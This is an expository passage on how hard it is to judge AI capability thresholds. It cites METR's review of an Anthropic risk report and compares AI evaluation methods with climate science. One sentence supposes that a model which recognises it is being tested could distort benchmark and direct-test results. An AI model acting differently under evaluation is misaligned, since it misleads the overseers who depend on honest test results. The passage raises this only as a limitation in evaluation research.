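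Even with direct evidence, people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

AI evaluators can draw on benchmark comparisons, direct tests, compute and staffing records, usage data, interviews, and randomised trials such as METR's work with programmers. These sources are less independent than they look. A model that recognises when it is being tested could distort the results of both benchmarks and direct tests. Employees who overestimate how much AI helps them may also use it more, so interviews and usage data could both overstate the benefit. Randomised trials avoid much of this problem,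 but they are slow and mostly cover ordinary work.

The two fields differ most in their use of process understanding. Climate scientists can estimate a cloud feedback partly from theory and detailed simulations of small areas, without relying on a correlation across global models. AI researchers cannot yet calculate from a training method how good a model will be at planning an experiment or finding a security flaw. They also lack good data on how benchmark scores relate to results in real use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed studying this relationship among its research aims.
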